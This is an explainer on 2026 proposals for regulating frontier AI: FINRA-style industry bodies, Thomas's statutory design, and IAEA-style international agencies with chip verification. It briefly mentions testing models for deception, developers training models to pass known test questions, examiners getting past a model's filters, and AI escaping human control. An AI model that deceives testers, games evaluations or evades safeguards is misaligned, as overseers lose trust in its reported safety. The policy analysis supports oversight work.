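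Less than three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further than his company had. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a standards body that would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores, so a small, efficient model would count if it performed well enough. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

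The labs would help write the early tests, but eventually the body would write held-out tests, whose questions no developer has seen, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Companies that agree to slow down would normally risk an antitrust suit. Hassabis does not discuss antitrust law, while Thomas wants Congress to write an exception to it.

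In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the body running "before year-end". Its backers soon included Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk spoke warmly of it (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and a regular opponent of licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

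Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent body reporting to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would have given both Wall Street firms and AI companies a say in safety standards. The Wall Street firms feared AI-assisted hacking, and the AI companies were tired of improvised interventions like the one against Fable 5. It was still unclear how the body would be funded and what its tests would cover.

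### What became of the Bessent plan

The White House drafted an executive order to create such a body, but the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) reports that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go any further.

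By 24 September, the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. 李 adds that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations.

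SAFA borrows FINRA's design but lacks its supervisor and its legal force, so it would be an industry association rather than a self-regulatory organisation.

The White House accord that followed on 29 September did not revive the Bessent plan. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). That describes FINRA better than the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor and no shared body writes rules or punishes anyone. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. By 3 October, Bessent himself was criticising AI "alarmism", though he conceded that safe development was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm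 AI Concerns*, 2026). As of early December, the administration has shown no public sign of returning to the plan, and the three companies have apparently not launched SAFA.

### Thomas's design in detail

On 30 July Thomas published a much fuller design, which remains the most complete of the group. He had changed his mind on three points since April. Companies would no longer each get one of the industry's board seats, the money would come from a charge on computing instead of fees on the labs, and the supervising agency would be built from CAISI instead of from scratch.

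Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join the body. The supervising agency would adjust that threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. Thomas gives this power to the agency because members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. Hassabis, by contrast, would have the standards body choose the benchmarks.

Thomas sees drawbacks in every candidate for supervisor. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulatory organisation but cannot test a model for biological threats, and a new agency could take years to set up. He settles on CAISI's model testers, who would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no regulatory role.

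Member companies would elect the industry governors together, which would make it harder for one company to push a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Hassabis envisions winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as independent governors. Thomas would prefer people with the temperament of an activist investor, since the board would judge disputes and approve rules that the technical staff had drafted.

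A new independent governor would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. On a board with five industry seats and seven independent ones, that means three industry votes and four independent votes. Neither group could pack the board alone, but either could keep a seat empty by rejecting every candidate. If the industry governors did this while three independent terms ran out, they would hold a majority of five to four. Thomas proposes no rule for vacancies. Letting governors stay until their successors take office would probably fix this.

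Thomas would give the agency the rule-making powers of both existing supervisors. It could require the body to write a rule on a particular subject, such as protecting model weights from theft, by a deadline set in law. If the body's response was inadequate, the agency could impose its own rule. Thomas expects the threat alone to be enough in most cases, because companies would rather draft a rule themselves than have one imposed on them. To keep a politicised agency from taking over the drafting, the law would limit the subjects on which the agency could intervene, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts review the result.

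The body would enforce its rules mainly through examinations. Staff who had no part in designing the tests would audit a developer's choice of training data, its training runs and its monitoring after release. Models used only within a company would also have to pass safety tests.

Suppose examiners got past the filters of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, in 3 of 200 attempts, and the company disputed the finding. The two sides would first try to agree on a repair. If they couldn't, the dispute would go to a formal decision, with appeals to the board, the supervising agency and a federal court. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring. The agency would handle the worst violations and could suspend the model or impose a large fine. It could also act directly if the body did nothing.

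Designated safety officers at each company would sign off on the tests. They might need a licence from the body, which would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer. Officers from all the companies would form a committee that could communicate directly with the board.

The budget would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, and these companies would pass the cost on to their customers. If they sold $400 billion of computing in a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $400 million, enough to pay 200 engineers $1 million each and leave $200 million for running tests. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate.

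Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the body had certified its American version. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers have no reason to cooperate, so the duty to comply would fall on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The agency would test popular open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company deploying one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

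Thomas concedes that this would control businesses better than individuals, but points out that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. This argument is weaker for the catastrophes the body exists to prevent, since a person trying to make a pathogen could download an open model and run it privately.

The full scheme needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the developers and shield it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met the agreed standards.

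| Proposal | Supervisor | Check before release | Funding | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Developer attests that it followed its own framework | Industry | Audits voluntary at first |
| Hassabis, July | Federal government; no agency named | Tests up to 30 days before release | Mostly industry | Later, once the tests work |
| Bessent plan, July | SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
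| Thomas, July | A rebuilt CAISI | Model must pass safety tests, including for internal use | Levy on computing | Yes, by statute |
| SAFA, September | None | Support for outside testing | Not public | No legal force |

### The advantages claimed

An industry-funded body could make small changes faster than a federal agency. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, which can take more than a year. Under FINRA's procedure, the body could replace an outdated hacking test the same day, and the supervisor would have time to object afterwards. Major rules would still take months, and a company could still challenge them in court.

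The argument about pay is also fairly strong. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far above any civil service salary. He admits that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay that much, draw its money from industry and skip the usual rule-making steps, but argues that it never has. This is a little overstated, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, though its salaries are far below $1 million.

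The body would get its expertise partly through those salaries and partly by borrowing company staff, who know about training methods that no outsider has seen. In *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, Michael Selig, who chairs the agency that oversees futures markets, made the general argument that modern markets are too complex and move too fast for government agencies to oversee alone, a view his audience probably already shared.

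The claim that the body would be insulated from politics is the hardest to accept in full. Thomas reasons that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies but has no power to remove the governors of a private nonprofit. That would protect examiners from political pressure over a particular company. However, the supervising agency, whose head would answer to the president, would approve the body's budget and could veto new governors and replace rules. The body would therefore be better protected than an ordinary agency in its daily work, but not much better protected in setting rules.

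The idea has also attracted people who usually oppose regulators, which matters in a divided Congress. The Cato Institute (2026) outlined how accredited evaluators might test frontier models and keep monitoring them after release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said the idea may be "our best shot", a year after the Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA.

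### When voluntary becomes mandatory

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepts that starting with a voluntary system may be pragmatic. But he told Kahn's readers that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

Hassabis partly answers Bengio. A bad test does more harm once it is compulsory, so it makes sense to try the tests first, and he writes that formal rules "could quickly follow". But he sets no date for them and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. NERC's history gives reason to worry about delay. The industry founded it in 1968, and its standards stayed voluntary until Congress made them binding in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to some 50 million people. Thomas answers Bengio better because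 his proposed statute would make membership compulsory from the start, though Congress would have to pass it. SAFA has no route to becoming compulsory.

The parties are closer on audits. Hassabis and Google both want outside auditors. Under Google's proposal, the audited company would have a chance to correct problems before the auditors' report became final, and the report would then go confidentially to the FARO. Confidentiality would protect security secrets, but the public would have to rely on the FARO's account of what the auditors had found.

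### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi advised the federal standards institute on AI. They argue that the success of such a body depends on five questions the proposals have left open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

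They compare industry funding to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. A public majority on the board helps, but they warn that independent members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Thomas's levy partly addresses the funding problem, because labs would not pay the body directly and so could not threaten to withhold the money. It works less well for Google, which sells computing as well as training frontier models. Industry governors must also approve each new independent member, so they could favour agreeable candidates for years without breaking any rule. Thomas's only answer to that is the supervisor's veto. FINRA's critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accuse it of favouring the firms that fund it.

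The security problem has no counterpart in finance. A body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies, and its findings could be dangerous. Google and Thomas both expect staff to hold security clearances. Clearances would control who sees the findings, but none of the proposals addresses the risk of keeping so many secrets in one place. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving detailed findings only to the lab concerned, and classifying the specifics of dangerous capabilities. They suggest setting these rules before the first dangerous capability is found.

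Thomas's strongest reply concerns access. Today a lab decides for each release what testers may see, but under his plan examiners could inspect every member, including its internal models. Hassabis's voluntary phase would leave that decision to the lab. Market salaries would attract testers, though people who expect to return to a lab may test it less strictly. The council proposal calls for scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules to make testing a career in its own right.

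Nobody has fully solved the problem of measuring whether a model is safe, because the science of testing models is immature. Updating tests quarterly and keeping the questions secret, as Hassabis proposes, would keep the tests fresh but would not show that a model that passes is safe. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. Google's annual audits look weaker than Thomas's examinations, but they come close to this approach.

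Their main remedy is to split the work three ways from the beginning:

- Neutral, non-industry money would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested".
- Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks.
- Public-interest institutions would carry out the tests, pairing, for example, the research organisation RAND with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

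This would stop a company from paying the people who decide what it must prove. Thomas could reply that separation gives up the main advantage of his model, because company engineers would no longer draft the rules and an underfunded standards group would fall behind. The proposal lets labs lend technical staff to build the tools, but it does not name a source of neutral funding. Without one, the standards would depend on the congressional budgets that an industry-funded body was supposed to avoid.

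### Rivals, courts and other countries

Smaller companies have a different complaint. Two days before OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of using safety as a pretext to form a "cartel". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his post about the rules: "The dispute is over who writes them."

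Thomas replies that compliance would cost little compared with the billions already spent on a frontier model, and that public comment and a supervising agency would expose rules designed to hurt competitors. This reply is reasonable for his own scheme but does not work for SAFA, where the three largest interested parties would write the standards with no agency to overrule them.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy for AI would be too. Courts have held that Congress may not let a private body make binding rules on its own, so Thomas requires the agency to approve every rule and lets it enforce the rules alongside the body. But if the Supreme Court struck down FINRA, it would probably strike down an AI version too. Each power Thomas gives the agency to satisfy the courts also gives the president another way to influence the body.

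Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept an American body funded by American companies as a legitimate judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and funding assessments of privacy and other rights. Google and Thomas prefer reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. That might satisfy governments that have their own testers, but most countries have no frontier developer and would rely on other countries' approvals. Reciprocity also covers only models that someone wants to sell abroad. Kahn points out that a government could build a powerful model for its own armed forces without ever needing American approval.

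## The case for an international agency

An American regulator, whether public or industry-funded, could control what companies sell in the United States and what American companies do, but it could not inspect a data centre in Shanghai or stop someone abroad from running a model whose weights a developer has published. Supporters of an international agency want the main AI powers to adopt the same minimum safety rules and let outsiders check compliance.

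The idea became prominent in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the suggestion three weeks later.

### Why national rules might not be enough

AI models cross borders easily because developers can sell access online or publish the weights, and thieves can copy them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many countries that could never build a frontier model can use one. The harm can also cross borders, since a pathogen designed in one country can infect people worldwide.

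Governments face the same race as companies. Suppose the United States and China would both prefer that neither release a certain kind of model until it has been tested for six months. By releasing early, the United States gains a lead if China waits and avoids falling behind if China doesn't. China has the same incentive, so both release early and end up worse off than if both had waited. A promise to wait changes this only if each side can see whether the other is keeping it, which is why most of these proposals are about verifying compliance.

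A smaller country might profit from lax rules by attracting developers who want to avoid strict ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with tax havens.

For now, though, this argument supports a deal between the United States and China better than it supports a global agency. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide, and most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. A national regulator in each country and a treaty between the two would cover most of the frontier. An agency would become more useful as training gets cheaper and more countries can do it. It would also give other governments some say over models that affect their citizens, which a bilateral deal would not.

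### Eight jobs for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs an international agency could do. Four concern science and access: supporting safety research, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing it to countries that lack it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

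"International Institutions for Advanced AI" groups the jobs that international bodies could do into four possible institutions. A commission would assess the evidence on advanced AI, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check compliance. A public-private partnership, modelled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, would give poorer countries access to advanced models. A joint laboratory would do safety research.

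Some of these jobs conflict. A partnership that spreads powerful models widely would also spread their dangers, and a joint laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, raise both problems themselves. They are also unsure whether a governance organisation could write standards fast enough, since international standard-setting is slow and frontier models are outdated a year later.

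### Inspecting sites, certifying countries and controlling chips

The most familiar design is an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Governments would declare their large data centres and planned training runs, and international inspectors would check the declarations. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, would also promote peaceful uses of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. It would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with their conduct, then monitor data centres remotely, with on-site inspection as a distant goal. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not settle its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

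Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the oversight of most companies to national regulators. If a company in the United Arab Emirates wanted to train a frontier model, the Emirati regulator would license the company, the training run and the data centre. The international body would check whether the Emirates had adopted the agreed standards in law and whether its regulator could enforce them. If the country failed this check, other members would refuse imports of products that rely on its AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips.

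This design would protect commercial secrets better than an inspectorate would, because a company would deal mainly with its own government. Small countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Usually a treaty member has to find the political will to punish another, and each hopes someone else will do it. If every member's law already contained the ban, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to prevent it. However, a member with a large market could leave and prompt others to follow.

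The import ban seems difficult to enforce. A customs officer can turn away an unsafe aircraft, but a car designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other car. A ban on selling the model itself would be much more practical.

Belfield would add a treaty on chips to the inspectorate. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars members from exporting nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless the material is placed under IAEA safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement would similarly bar exports of the best AI chips to countries that failed inspection. Few companies make these chips or the machines used to produce them, and most are in the United States or allied countries. The agreement would restrict fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips sold. A buyer could not rely on a stockpile for long, because each generation of chips soon goes out of date.

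The treaty would start with a registry of who owns each chip, which could work with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Later, chips might have to respond to a coded signal, and the delay in each response would show roughly where the chip was. Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling, divide the world into countries that are allowed the chips and countries that aren't, and probably leave China out. China, the United States' main rival, has its own chipmakers, so the treaty would have much less power over it than over importers such as the Emirates.

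| Design | What the body checks | Who deals with companies | What happens after a failure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Data centres and training runs | International inspectors and national regulators | A report to member states, which decide what to do | IAEA |
| Certifier of countries | National laws and regulators | Mostly national regulators | Members restrict imports and perhaps chip sales | Aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies |
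| Inspectorate with a chip treaty | Data centres, training runs and chip ownership | International inspectors and national regulators | Members stop selling the country advanced chips | IAEA and NPT |

### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest part of AI to inspect. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, and a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

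10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore do the run with 29,000 chips in 100 days. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs around 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. The developer has to buy the chips from a seller and get the power from a supplier. In 2024, Belfield thought that runs could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. A run of that size would occupy 58 million of these chips for 100 days and would be impossible to hide.

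An inspector who found the chips would still not know what they had been used for. A site with 100,000 of them could finish the 10^26 run in 29 days, so an inspector who visited once a year might arrive long after it ended. A company with a million chips uses 365 million chip-days a year, and the run would account for 0.8% of them. The company's records would have to be accurate to better than 1% for an inspector to notice the run among ordinary work for customers.

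Nuclear inspectors also cannot account for all the material at large plants. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that eight kilograms may be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with cameras, seals and continuous monitoring. Belfield describes an equivalent for AI in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run, but the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

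The figures in the certification proposal show how hard it is to set thresholds. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, licensing models trained with more than 10^24 operations and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. But 1,000 of the chips assumed in this calculation could do 10^24 operations in 29 days, so a data centre too small to need a licence could train a model that needs one.

Even a perfect count would miss a lot. In 2023 Ho and colleagues estimated that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that comes from cheaper chips. But if better methods cut the operations needed to train a model from today's 10^26 to 10^25, a developer could match it with 2,900 chips in 100 days. After a further tenfold cut, 290 chips would be enough.

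A developer can also improve a finished model with further training, in smaller jobs spread over several sites. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes and fit on an ordinary consumer drive. Once a developer has trained a model, counting chips doesn't reveal whether its staff are using that model to build the next one.

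Chip inspections would be most useful for enforcing a limit on very large training runs. They would do much less to show whether a country's existing models were safe, and they would become less useful whenever someone found a way to train models with less computing power.

### What the older bodies have achieved

Belfield counts 178 members of the IAEA, nearly as many as the 193 in the United Nations. The agency has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to inspections and related work. That budget is close to the $400 million that Thomas's levy on computing might raise for an American body alone.

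The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited the reactors it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. During those years Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, and more than 140 countries have brought it into force. An AI inspectorate limited to registered data centres would miss unregistered ones in the same way, which is a good argument for tracking chips from the factory.

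IAEA inspectors found North Korea's violation, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. The inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

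The IAEA's record in Iran is more mixed. Its inspections produced good evidence for years but did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. An exile group, not the IAEA, exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, until the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed them. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day.

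These cases make the agency look worse than it is, because compliance attracts little attention. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees probably account for much of the difference, and nobody can say how much the inspections contributed.

Aviation offers better evidence that pressure on countries can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves punishment to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own assessments against ICAO standards and downgrades countries that fall short. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the US but not add new ones. Mexico changed its law, strengthened its regulator and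 regained the top rating in September 2023. India took a little over a year to recover from a downgrade in 2014, while Thailand took more than nine years to recover from its own.

Airlines lose money when their government's oversight falls short, so they have a reason to press it to improve. Shipowners have a similar incentive, because ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that neglect international standards. A frontier AI developer shut out of large markets would probably lobby its government just as hard.

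Anti-money-laundering rules show that an international body can put pressure on countries by listing them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews each country's laws and how well they work, and puts countries with serious gaps on its "grey list". It has no power to fine anyone, but banks become wary of doing business in those countries. Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in March 2022 and came off in February 2024 after tightening enforcement.

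In a 2022 review, FATF found that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and rules against financial crime, up from 36% in 2012, but that most were much weaker at putting them into practice. Under an AI certifier, every country could likewise easily end up with a frontier AI law while few have anyone able to test a model.

None of these systems puts much pressure on the most powerful countries. FATF has criticised the United States since 2006 for letting people hide who owns a company, but has never put it on the grey list. The IAEA inspects the declared nuclear powers only where they volunteer. An AI agency would have to put strong pressure on the most powerful countries, because the United States and China are the ones that most need inspecting.

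Trager and colleagues cite a review of international treaties that found agreements linked to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims. The aviation and money-laundering cases fit that finding. Both depend on large markets that a country cannot do without, and on the governments of those markets agreeing on the rules.

### The argument over the nuclear comparison

The proposal for an "IAEA for AI" has attracted so much criticism that scholars now study the comparison itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and many conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake.

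Critics first object that everyone had seen Hiroshima before governments founded the IAEA, while experts still disagree about what advanced AI could do. Belfield replied in 2024 that the leading states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would settle more of the question. Testing has since given governments a good deal of evidence, such as the British results on Mythos 5, but it hasn't produced agreement on what to do. A government that sees a model as a powerful weapon may want to build it faster.

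Another objection is that inspectors cannot weigh software as they can uranium. Belfield answers that training needs expensive chips and huge amounts of electricity, which inspectors can find. That is a good reply for large training runs, but chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. A country that receives a bomb design still has to make the plutonium, while anyone who receives the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

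Some critics call the IAEA a failure, while Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful. The record supports neither view fully. The IAEA became good at finding violations after Iraq, but it depends on governments to act on them. A frontier model might also improve much faster than a country can build a bomb, in which case action delayed by years of dispute in the Security Council would come too late.

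The most serious problem is political. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, compare two attempts to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because both superpowers already had large arsenals, could destroy each other, and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this reading, the United States and China will accept limits on AI only when each thinks racing is more dangerous than restraint. China would probably see a chip treaty among American allies much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

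Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that a historical case can be useful because its differences from the present warn people what won't work if copied. The early nuclear proposals also show that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a decisive technology. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they give little support to building an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

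### The politics of 2026

Britain has made the most prominent new proposal. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
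- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham fears that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

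The compact proposes no new agency, inspectors or penalties. In Ho and colleagues' terms, it would set standards and help countries apply them, with independent checks by a party not yet named. Hassabis's standards body, which he hopes other countries will join, could do some of these checks. Britain is leaving its own AI law until later, so it will be asking other governments to accept principles it has not yet made binding at home.

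China already has an international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found at a signing in Shanghai on 16 July. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media, and its accounts mention no power to inspect or punish. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, and the organisation is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places over five years, which suggests that access to AI will matter at least as much as safety.

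Chinese officials acknowledge the dangers. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China would improve its laws and standards to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. A Chinese AI safety framework, first published in 2024, includes the risk that future systems escape human control. Such statements make talks with China more plausible, but they don't commit China to allow foreign inspectors into its data centres.

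Guterres attended the signing and called the new body a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN's own arrangements are more modest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. It can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

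The United States opposes new international bodies to oversee AI. Before the G20 talks, a White House official said that Washington would press other members not to create any (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The administration wants other countries to follow its lead even though its own officials disagree about AI policy (Curi 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could reduce the Manchester Compact to general principles or stop it.

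Britain and other willing countries could start an agency without the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest considering a small founding group while talks on a broad agreement continue, and think the group might help bring that agreement about. Ho and colleagues warn that such clubs can find it harder to recruit other countries later. A club that included the EU would have some leverage, because the Commission can already order a frontier model off the European market. It would have much less leverage over chips, since Nvidia is American. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need, but threatening to withhold them from factories that supply the United States would mean a trade war with an ally.

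## The case against a new regulator

Opponents of a frontier AI regulator have different reasons for their position. Some object to delay, some distrust officials, and others think courts can do the job. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

The argument intensified in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon backed away from the idea. By July its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

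### Delay and compliance costs

While a regulator holds back a model, the people who would have used it go without. Out of Control's newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Hassett, argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because a drug treats a particular disease while a model can help hospitals, laboratories and software companies at once. It notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while many AI models are obsolete in 10 to 15 months. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro (2026) of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, instead compares AI models to new aircraft, whose safety reviews he puts at five to nine years.

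Both comparisons overstate the likely delay. Most of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug is spent on laboratory work and human trials, and the FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months. Warner's bill gives the government 21 days with a frontier model, and Hassabis suggests up to 30. However, an agency with too few testers that had to approve every model could easily take much longer.

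Compliance costs are a separate problem because they don't shrink with the company. If paperwork and testing cost $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 50% for a start-up that earns $20 million. *Out of Control* concludes that "paperwork favors the powerful".

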